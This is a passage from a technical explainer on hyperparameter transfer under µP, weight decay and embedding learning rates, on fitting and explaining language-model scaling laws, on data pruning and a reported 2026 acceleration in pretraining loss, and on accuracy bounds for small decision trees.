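| Change in output per step | 0.256 | 4.096 | 0.256 |
| Update as a share of the weight | 1.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

With the old learning rate, one step would change the output by four times its original size. µP divides the rate by 16, which restores the change seen in the small network. The initial weights shrink only by a factor of 4, so each update is 4 times smaller relative to the weights.

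Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, put this argument in a form that experimenters can check:

relative change in output = (update alignment ÷ weight alignment) × relative change in weights.

Alignment is the size of a layer's output divided by the largest size possible for weights and inputs of that magnitude. It is 1 when the weights and inputs point in the same direction and about 1/√n when they are unrelated, where n is the layer's width. µP assumes that alignment is about 1 for updates and about 1/√n for weights. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment is then √n, which rises fourfold from 16 at width 256 to 64 at width 4,096. A fourfold drop in the relative size of updates cancels this increase exactly.

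Other parts of a transformer need different rules. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token without summing over the width, so its learning rate should not change with the width. The output layer should start with weights of size 1/n instead of 1/√n. Attention compares pairs of vectors of length d through their dot products, and µP divides these by d instead of the usual √d because training makes the vectors correlated. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that if a developer divided one global learning rate by the width, the hidden layers would be stable but the embeddings of a very wide model would hardly learn.

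### Frozen features and learned features

Theorists arrived at µP by asking what a network becomes as its width goes to infinity. The answer depends on how the initial weights and learning rates change with width. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network with n hidden units, which computes f(x) = Σvᵢuᵢx. With standard initialisation, each uᵢ is about 1 in size and each vᵢ about 1/√n. One step of ordinary gradient descent changes vᵢ by ηθuᵢ and uᵢ by ηθvᵢ, where θ depends on the example and the error but not on the width. The changes to the vᵢ alone alter the output by ηθxΣuᵢ², or about ηθxn, so with a fixed learning rate the output grows without limit as the network gets wider.

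A learning rate of 1/n prevents the explosion, but each uᵢ then changes by only about θ/n^1.5. At width 4,096 that is θ/262,144, so the hidden units barely change and nearly all the learning happens in the output weights. In the limit, the network's features, the quantities its hidden layers compute from the input, stay as they were at random initialisation. The network becomes a kernel method, like a support vector machine whose kernel comes from random weights. Theorists can analyse this limit in detail, but it omits feature learning, which is much of what makes neural networks useful and the reason developers pretrain large models.

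µP instead starts each vᵢ at a size of about 1/n, and uses a learning rate of 1/n for the vᵢ and n for the uᵢ. (These rates differ from Adam's because the steps of gradient descent depend on the size of the gradient.) Each uᵢ now changes by about θ, and the output changes by an amount that doesn't depend on the width, so both layers keep learning however wide the network is. Greg Yang and Edward Hu classified the possible limits in 2021 and identified µP as the scaling that updates every layer as much as possible without an explosion.

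If a network approaches a limit as it widens, its best learning rate should approach one too. Tuning the rate on a small network and reusing it on a large one is useful only because the best rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does. If the loss settled as early, the small network would perform about as well as the large one, and nobody would need to train the large one. Yang and colleagues admitted that they could not explain why the rate settles first. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Soufiane Hayou has since given the first formal proof that the best rate transfers across widths, but only for linear networks.

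### Tuning GPT-3 for 7% of its training cost

The best-known test of µP used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Yang and colleagues shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They tried random combinations of settings on this small model and used the best ones to train the full model. The search used 7% as much computing as the full training run. The resulting model beat the published results for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests and was comparable to the published 13-billion-parameter version. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it scored 72.0% without worked examples, compared with the published 67.4%. It did worse on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, when the prompt included a few examples, scoring 74.7% compared with the published 79.1%.

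µP may not deserve all the credit for this. To rule out differences in code, Yang and colleagues also retrained GPT-3 with its original settings and got a validation loss of 2.03, compared with 1.98 for their own model. They discovered afterwards that the retrained model used a different method of representing word positions in its attention layers. They had also trained the µP model with 32-bit numbers, after repeated numerical failures, while the baseline used 16-bit numbers. Either difference could explain part of the improvement.

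A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gives cleaner evidence. With the same computing budget, Yang and colleagues could test either 5 combinations of settings on a 40-million-parameter model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. Tuning the full model directly gave a median score of 35.00 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while transferring settings from the small model gave 35.33. Transfer was also more reliable, with a 25th percentile of 35.27 against 33.62. When they copied the small model's settings without µP, training failed.

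Yang and colleagues also tuned a 13-million-parameter model and used its settings for BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model. This lowered the test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, and the tuning took about as much compute in total as training BERT-large once. They did not expect µP to transfer settings for dropout or other regularisation, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model.

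### Who uses µP

Several developers who published their training recipes used versions of µP. Kosson and colleagues cite the reports on Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. Developers also used µP for the video model *Summer-22B* (2026), moving settings from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, and from 1,000 to 100,000 training steps, with little adjustment.

There is only indirect evidence that the best-known commercial models used scaling rules like µP. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest µP. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the µP paper, which several OpenAI employees co-wrote. Kosson and colleagues infer that such models probably used similar rules, but the developers have not published enough detail to confirm it.

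### Weight decay overrides the theory

µP's derivation describes the start of training, and Kosson and colleagues tested whether its assumptions hold later. They began with a puzzle about weight decay. The usual version of AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. When µP divides η by 16, the developer can leave λ alone, so that the product ηλ also falls by a factor of 16. Or the developer can multiply λ by 16 and keep the product the same, which practitioners call independent weight decay. Several groups had found that learning rates transferred well only with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this on language models of up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens.

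This finding is hard to reconcile with the theory. Updates tend to lengthen the weight vector and decay shortens it, until the two effects balance. The size of an update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). If λ stays the same, cutting η 16-fold makes relative updates 4 times smaller, as µP prescribes, but the learning rate transfers badly. It transfers well with independent weight decay, even though relative updates eventually reach the same size at every width, which contradicts µP.

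Measurements inside the networks explained the contradiction. The alignment ratio started at a value that depended on width, as µP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. From then on, relative updates had to be equal at all widths to produce equal changes in the output. Unlike standard weight decay, independent weight decay made them equal.

The alignment ratio falls because real training uses large batches. A gradient step adds up contributions from every token in the batch. When the network processes one of these tokens again, that token's own contribution is fully aligned with it, while the others are nearly unrelated and act as noise. Each piece of noise is weak, but in a large batch there are many of them. Kosson and colleagues analysed a simplified model with n inputs and B tokens per batch, and found that update alignment is roughly

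√(1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ)),

where φ measures how strongly the gradients of different tokens agree. Early in training they agree well, φ is large, and the alignment is close to 1. Later φ falls towards zero. With about a million tokens per batch, the formula then gives 1/16 at width 256 and 1/64 at width 4,096. These are the same as the alignments of random weights, so the ratio is 1 at both widths. µP's derivation lets the width go to infinity while the batch stays finite, but the batches in these experiments held far more tokens than the layers had units.

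According to Kosson and colleagues, µP's remaining effect is a kind of warmup. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training to avoid instability. Combining a lower learning rate (η) with a higher weight decay (λ) also makes the early updates smaller without changing their eventual relative size. For a network 16 times as wide, the updates start at one-sixteenth of the size they would have without µP's scaling and catch up over time.

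Kosson and colleagues tested this interpretation by removing µP's scaling and changing the warmup instead. Increasing the learning rate linearly over half of the training run did not restore good transfer. An additional warmup factor that rose exponentially from 1/16 to 1 did, although it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. This is good evidence that much of µP's benefit comes from the early phase of training. But they tested only the learning-rate rule, with AdamW, and left out µP's special treatment of attention and its smaller initial output weights.

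Some transfer is possible without weight decay. When Kosson and colleagues trained without it, their results fell between those of the two versions. The alignment assumptions still failed, but relative updates again became similar across widths because the weights kept growing.

### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which of µP's rules matter most. Their baseline used one learning rate for the whole network, divided by the width. It differed from µP in four ways: a lower learning rate for the embedding layer, larger initial output weights, a lower learning rate for the normalisation layers, and the usual √d scaling in attention. They tested all 16 combinations of these choices on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048, training each model for 10,000 steps of about a million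 tokens.

They measured three aspects of transfer: how well a smooth formula predicts the loss at each width and learning rate, whether an error in the chosen rate raises the loss more as the model grows, and how close the final loss is to the best available. Standard settings did nearly as well as µP on the last two. But with standard settings, training was often unstable near the best learning rate, so the formula's prediction error was about three times as large as with µP.

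Kalra and Barkeshli made the baseline match µP on all three measures just by no longer reducing the embedding layer's learning rate with width. When they lowered that layer's learning rate in µP, the instabilities came back. Lowering it early in a µP run left the final loss about 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and raising it early in a standard run eliminated the instabilities. They don't have a full explanation for the surprising result that training one layer too slowly makes the whole network unstable.

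The other changes had less effect, except for attention scaling. Restoring the usual attention scaling in µP made transfer fragile, but so did adding µP's attention scaling to the standard baseline. The effect of attention scaling therefore depends on the other rules, and adopting µP's rules one at a time can make transfer worse.

The abstract attributes the "overwhelming benefit" of µP to the embedding layer, but both setups in the comparison divided the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, which is the central rule in µP's derivation. The experiment therefore shows which of the remaining rules matter, but doesn't show that developers can do without the central one. It also supports the warning Yang and colleagues gave in 2022 about lowering a single learning rate for all layers. The theory correctly predicted which layer would learn too slowly, but not that this would destabilise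 training.

Kalra and Barkeshli's results also qualify what Kosson and colleagues found about weight decay. The most stable combinations of rules transferred well without weight decay, and adding it was not enough to fix the unstable ones. Weight decay made the loss more predictable but increased the final loss when every model trained for the same number of steps. The two studies are compatible if weight decay matters more in long runs and with particular combinations of rules, but neither tested this directly. Kalra and Barkeshli trained no model larger than about a billion parameters, and they trained each configuration only once, so small differences between combinations could be due to chance.

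### A fitted formula against µP

A developer can also ignore the theory, measure the best learning rate at several small scales and fit a curve. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared this approach with µP on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For the fitted approach, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, using up to seven learning rates. They then fitted

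best learning rate = 38.4588 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509),

where N is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data. The exponents imply that doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14%, and that going from 120 billion to 500 billion tokens lowers it by about 39%.

The constant in the printed formula may be a misprint, so the formula needs checking before anyone uses it to calculate a learning rate. With N in parameters and D in tokens, it gives about 0.00005 for the 1-billion-parameter model at 120 billion tokens, but Zhou and colleagues list 0.00072. If N counts only the parameters active for each token, the listed rates for all five model sizes are within about 5% of ten times the formula's values.

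For µP, Zhou and colleagues searched learning rates and initial weight sizes on models with 2 billion parameters, then used published rules to adjust the settings for width, depth, weight decay and training length. They applied the results to a 4-billion-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model that uses 1.3 billion parameters per token, both trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted learning rate gave better results than µP at both sizes. After a further 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.51% with the fitted rate and 42.23% with µP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a Chinese equivalent, it scored 42.81% and 40.58%. For the larger model, they published only curves, which show the fitted rate ahead throughout training.

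This comparison was realistic, but it was a poor test of µP's theory. The 4-billion-parameter target was only 1.5 times as wide as the model used for tuning, and the 12-billion-parameter target only twice as wide, whereas Yang and colleagues had transferred across a factor of 16. The main theoretical rule therefore made only a small adjustment, and the result depended more on the others. For example, moving from 200 billion to 500 billion tokens multiplies the learning rate by 0.63 under the training-length rule but by 0.73 under the fitted formula. The larger model also had 30 layers instead of 18. Because Zhou and colleagues changed width, depth and training length together, we can't tell which rule was at fault. They also did not try several learning rates at 12 billion parameters, which would have shown how far each method's choice was from the best learning rate.

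Their diagnostic experiments are more informative. They searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, output layer, routing layers and remaining parameters, but this hardly improved on a single rate. This seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli's result, possibly because the networks were only 256 to 768 units wide and the conflict between the embedding layer and the hidden layers grows with width. Even at these widths, the best embedding rates were about 1.2 to 3 times the best single rate.

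Zhou and colleagues also found that attention scores did not explode as their standard networks grew wider, although µP's theory implies that they should. These networks used QK-Norm, which normalises the vectors that attention compares. When they calculated the scores without this step, the scores grew with width as the theory predicts. QK-Norm, a change to the architecture, had evidently solved one of the problems that µP addresses.

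Fitting a formula requires many training runs at several scales, and the formula may fail outside the range of the data. Fitting and theory also overlap, as Kalra and Barkeshli point out, because a developer can rewrite any fitted rule as a scaling of the learning rate that keeps the best setting constant. A developer can also take the main dependence on width from theory and use a fit to correct the remaining error.

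### Depth, batch size, training length and new architectures

µP's original theory covers only width. Developers also add layers, use larger batches and train for longer, and each change needs its own rule. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total. Under newer rules for depth, doubling the number of layers halves each addition, so that the total doesn't grow with depth. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, derive this rule and one for weight decay from limits on the spectral norm, which also motivated Muon. They extend the theory to grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several attention heads share some of their weights. But researchers still disagree about whether learning rates transfer reliably across depth, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026).

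*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) combines µP with a rule that increases batch size in proportion to the square root of the width, so a model 16 times as wide would use a batch 4 times as large.

Changes in training length are harder to handle. The theory assumes a fixed number of steps, but developers who want the lowest loss for their computing budget train larger models on more data, so the number of steps in Kalra and Barkeshli's setting grows roughly as the square of the width. In their experiments on this kind of training, stronger weight decay made transfer less robust, even with the product ηλ held constant. Reducing ηλ as 1/n² made the best learning rate shift less with width but changed the shape of the loss curves, and they left the correct rule as an open question. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) proposes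 transferring the effective learning rate, which depends on both η and λ, instead of η alone.

Results on new architectures are mostly encouraging. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) tested µP on models that reuse their layers and on mixtures of experts. The best learning rate at width 128 remained nearly optimal up to width 1,024, with a loss difference of at most 0.8%. Even this small difference matters, because a slight reduction in loss can take a lot of extra computing. *LpWM* (2026) applied µP to a model that learns to predict its environment, and the learning rate usually transferred across widths.

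Some designs need a new derivation. For nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weight and activation vectors at fixed lengths, *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* reports that the learning rate did not transfer with the original settings. In a modified version, νGPT, it transferred almost perfectly without raising the loss.

### When a rule outlasts its derivation

µP is a theory-derived method, because its rules for scaling learning rates came out of the mathematics and developers then adopted them. Its usefulness does not confirm the whole derivation. The alignment assumption fails soon after training starts, and the version that works best relies on a form of weight decay that cancels µP's scaling later on. Practitioners found that combination by experiment.

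The derivation is nonetheless right about the start of training, when gradients point in similar directions and an excessive learning rate can do lasting damage. This makes µP's success easier to explain than that of Adam, whose original convergence proof was wrong. It also explains why a suitable warmup can replace much of µP. The theory also shows that different layers need different learning rates, which a search for one global rate would miss.

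But learning rates can transfer even when µP's exact conditions are not met. Katie Everett and colleagues found in 2024 that standard initialisation, with a separate learning-rate rule for each layer, worked at least as well as full µP. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) reports that one new optimiser kept nearly the same best learning rate from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, although it violates the spectral conditions that µP usually requires. A different theory, based on how smooth the loss is when measured in a way that suits the optimiser, predicted this. Because several sets of assumptions can lead to successful transfer, success alone doesn't show which set is correct.

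The main problem this uncertainty creates for developers is that they don't know in advance when the rule will fail. A valid derivation would identify the batch sizes, training lengths and architectures for which transfer holds, but the current one assumes conditions that large training runs do not meet. Testing the rule at an intermediate size is therefore sensible. A developer who tunes at width 256 and plans to train at width 4,096 can try a few learning rates at width 1,024, where the hidden layers have one-sixteenth as many weights as in the final model. If the best rate has already changed, the developer can adjust it before paying for the full run.

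## Predicting loss from model size and data

A developer who has a rule for the learning rate must still choose the model's size and how much text to train it on. Testing several full-sized models would cost too much, so developers fit a scaling law to the losses of many small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one.

### Fitting the formula

The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

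L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss, E. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data.

Hoffmann's printed constants did not agree with the team's own advice on how to allocate a computing budget. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues therefore reconstructed the data from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. Each penalty follows a power law, which means it shrinks by the same percentage with every doubling. With these values, the reduction is 21% for doubling the model size and 22% for doubling the data.

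Researchers can also directly measure the best model size for a given amount of compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model has to see fewer tokens for the same C. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and compared them at 12 levels of compute. At each level, an intermediate size did best, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest saw too little text. The researchers then fitted a power law, N ∝ C^x, to these best sizes.

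Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the compute formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N² (*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, 2026). A budget of 10^24 operations then gives N = √(10^24/120), or about 91 billion parameters, trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu's constants, the predicted loss is 1.96, of which 1.82 is unavoidable and the penalties for limited model size and limited data add about 0.07 each.

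OpenAI had trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. A model trained in that ratio with 10^24 operations would have about 310 billion parameters and a predicted loss only 0.013 higher than the balanced model's. But a balanced model could match that loss with about 61% of the compute. Developers who expect heavy use often go well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

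### Why two teams gave different advice

GPT-3 was so large for its data partly because of an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.88, or as C^0.73 after they corrected for batch size. Under the corrected rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's exponent was about 0.5, so the developer should instead multiply both by 3.2. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has about 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute.

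Porian and colleagues found the causes of the disagreement by reproducing Kaplan's result on two collections of web text and then changing the setup one step at a time:

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
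| Optimiser and batch size tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team left out the computation in the output layer, which is about 10% of the total in the larger models but up to 90% in the smallest. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also traces the disagreement to counting, since Kaplan excluded the embedding parameters and Hoffmann included them. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models needed extra text to get past it. This made the best amount of data look too large at small scales, so it seemed to grow slowly as computation increased. The batches were also so large that the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps. Hoffmann had blamed the learning-rate decay, which turned out to matter little.

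### A success of measurement

These corrections all came from careful accounting and tuning, not from learning theory. So did the best-known success of scaling laws. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of the compute.

Theory influenced the shape of the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the three terms with a standard decomposition from learning theory, which separates unavoidable error from the errors due to a limited hypothesis class and a limited sample. But classical arguments suggested exponents of about ½, and the fitted ones are nearer 0.35, so developers had to get the numbers from experiments. With an exponent of ½, a hundred times as much data would cut the data penalty by a factor of 10, but with 0.366 the factor is only 5.4.

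Deriving the exponents would still be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much compute developers saved by moving from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's, but it must assume that Hoffmann's formula is correct. Developers could use a derivation to judge how far to trust such a formula and whether different data would improve it.

### Where the exponents might come from

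One family of theories starts from the dimension of the data. Suppose realistic inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions, and a model with N parameters divides that surface into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the model fits a linear function within each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width and its squared error to the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). With ten dimensions, the loss falls as N^(−0.4). Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed this in 2020. The theory is difficult to apply to text because nobody has a reliable way to measure the dimension of text.

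Spectral theories break the task into components of decreasing strength, given by the eigenvalues of the model's features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this with polynomial curve fitting, where gradient descent in effect fits the low-degree parts first and uses the higher degrees for the remainder. If component k contributes k^(−(1+s)) to the loss and the model has learned the first n, the remaining components add up to roughly n^(−s), a power law. Researchers can calculate learning curves this way for kernel methods, whose features are fixed, but the calculation doesn't carry over directly to language models, which learn their features during training.

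Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network instead learns discrete skills, starting with those needed most often. If skill k is needed with frequency k^(−(1+a)) and a model can hold a number of skills proportional to N, the same sum gives a penalty of N^(−a). The theory also links the two exponents in the scaling law. In D tokens, skill k comes up about D·k^(−(1+a)) times. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, the model learns about D^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the data penalty falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). For a = 0.348, the predicted data exponent is 0.26, well below Besiroglu's 0.366. But Hoffmann's original fit to essentially the same experiments gave exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, which is close to what the theory predicts.

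Yizhou Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the power law comes from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so wider layers have less interference between features.

Power laws can arise in many ways, so finding one is weak evidence for any of these theories. In 2026, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. Predicting the value of an exponent is a better test of a theory. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the general form of scaling laws from known regularities of language, such as how word frequencies fall with rank, but leaves the exponents' values to later work.

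### Calculating an exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted values for the data exponent. It proposes that more training text helps mainly by letting a model use words further back.

They measured two properties of a body of text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). A correlation estimated from P tokens has random error of about P^(−1/2), so the model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than this. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the greatest usable distance, n = P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the limit falls as

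P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should therefore extend the usable distance 3.7 times and cut the excess loss by about 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the measured values γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give an exponent of 0.141.

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on different amounts of each text. The observed exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error (±0.013 for TinyStories and ±0.025 for WikiText). The theory also implies that the learning curves for different context lengths should coincide after a particular rescaling, and they nearly did. This is a harder test than matching one slope, because a wrong β or γ would visibly separate the curves.

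A developer would still have to train at least one good model before making a prediction, because counting word sequences can't give γ for long contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of their own trained models. They measured how one model's loss varies with context length and used this to predict how loss varies with the amount of data. Different architectures gave similar values of γ, which supports their view that it is a property of the text.

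In the largest experiments, usable distances also reached only a few dozen tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change with more data. The theory doesn't cover how model size affects loss. Its exponent also isn't necessarily a hard limit, since convolutional networks learn some artificial languages faster than the formula predicts.

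### Choosing examples to beat the power law

Scaling laws usually assume that the training examples are a random sample. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues used a solvable model to work out what would happen if developers chose the examples instead. In their model, a linear classifier learns to copy another from labelled examples.

A rough argument shows why choosing examples helps. Let ε be the angle between the two classifiers' boundaries. A random example is useful only if it falls in the wedge where the classifiers disagree, which happens with probability proportional to ε. Each useful example shrinks ε by a roughly constant fraction, so a random example shrinks it by about cε² on average, where c is a constant, and the error falls as 1/P after P examples. If every example comes from near the boundary, nearly all are useful, so each shrinks ε by about cε and the error falls exponentially.

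The analysis also showed that it is best to keep the hard examples near the boundary when data are plentiful, but better to keep the easy ones when data are scarce, because easy examples give a clearer idea of the boundary's overall direction. Experiments with image networks confirmed this. Sorscher and colleagues also saw error fall faster than a power law on CIFAR-10, photographed house numbers and ImageNet when they discarded a larger share of larger datasets. On ImageNet, they could drop about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

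Identifying which examples to keep is the hard part. Most of the scoring methods that had worked on small datasets did badly on ImageNet, and the best ones needed labels and a lot of computation. In the solvable model, the power law eventually returns if the score is imperfect. Pruning also doesn't reduce the need to collect data, since finding an example in a wedge of size ε requires searching roughly 1/ε candidates.

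Later results at larger scale were more modest. In 2023 Kushal Tirumala and colleagues removed near-duplicates and overly typical documents from web text, which reduced the computation needed to train a 6.7-billion-parameter language model by about 20%, a useful reduction but far from an exponential improvement. In 2024 Sachin Goyal and colleagues found, with models trained on images and captions, that strict filtering was best for short training runs but worse for long ones, because the models trained on the same few good examples too many times. As in Sorscher's theory, the best way to select data depended on how much data the model could use.

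### The acceleration of 2026

A fitted scaling law describes models trained with one set of methods, and the trend can change when methods and spending change. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's pretraining losses on its own code. The loss defined above, also called log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model, which began to solve open problems in mathematics.

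In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record of 13 models, but left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. Under a standard scaling law, the annual improvement should instead shrink if compute grows by the same factor every year, because the loss above the floor E then falls by the same percentage each year.

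This doesn't refute Hoffmann's formula, which predicts loss from model size and data, not from date. OpenAI did not publish the size, data or compute of each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. Loss also fell unusually slowly in the years before 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, because chips were scarce and there were cheaper ways to improve a model.

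In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used compute it previously couldn't exploit. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, crediting mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent automation, though AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. On either account, progress during the slow years was a poor guide to what the next models could achieve.

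Better methods can change any of the constants in a scaling law, including the exponents. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A mixture-of-experts design might be only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A law fitted to ordinary networks would then predict too high a loss for the new design, and the design would look hardly worth adopting in small experiments.

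The size of the 2026 improvement also depends on the floor, which OpenAI says it does not know. In Besiroglu's fit, the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.18) when developers divide their compute well. If that exponent held for OpenAI's code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 13 times the compute with a floor of 0.5, and about 120 times with a floor of 0.65. The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz mentions that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect comparisons with later models.

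Even an accurate prediction of loss is a poor guide to what the finished product can do. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to perplexity that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 scored 137, with a lower loss than either at 0.876. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

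## Theory of when a simple, readable model is accurate enough

Scaling laws help developers who have already decided to build a large model. In courts, hospitals and banks, it is often unclear whether a large model is necessary. A judge can check a three-rule model by hand, and theory can help predict when such a model loses little or no accuracy compared with a large one.

### Counting small decision trees

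A decision tree with three questions has four leaves, or labelled end points. If each question tests one of 20 yes-or-no features, there are 5 ways to arrange the questions, 20³ = 8,000 ways to choose their features and 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the leaves. The hypothesis class therefore contains at most 640,000 trees.

The earlier bound for finite classes applied only to rules that make no training mistakes. Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Risk analysis for tree predictors*, gives a version without that restriction. If the learner picks the tree with the lowest training error on m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

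true error ≤ lowest true error in the class + √( (2/m) ln(2|H|/δ) ).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.058, so the chosen tree is at most 5.8 percentage points worse than the best three-question tree. Trees of unlimited size can produce every labelling of the 2²⁰ possible inputs, which raises ln|H| from about 13 to about 727,000. The same guarantee then requires about 426 million examples.

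But the best small tree may be much worse than the best large one. Suppose the best three-question tree has an error of 30% and the best fifteen-question tree has an error of 28%. The bound then guarantees the following:

| Training examples | Error limit, three questions | Error limit, fifteen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35.8% | 40.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.6% | 29.2% |

The larger tree has the better guarantee once there are more than about 105,000 examples. In practice it may become more accurate than the smaller one much sooner, because the guarantees are only upper limits on error. On some tasks, a small tree fails however much data it has. If the features are independent coin tosses and the label depends on whether an even number of them came up heads, a three-question tree does no better than guessing.

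### The Rashomon set

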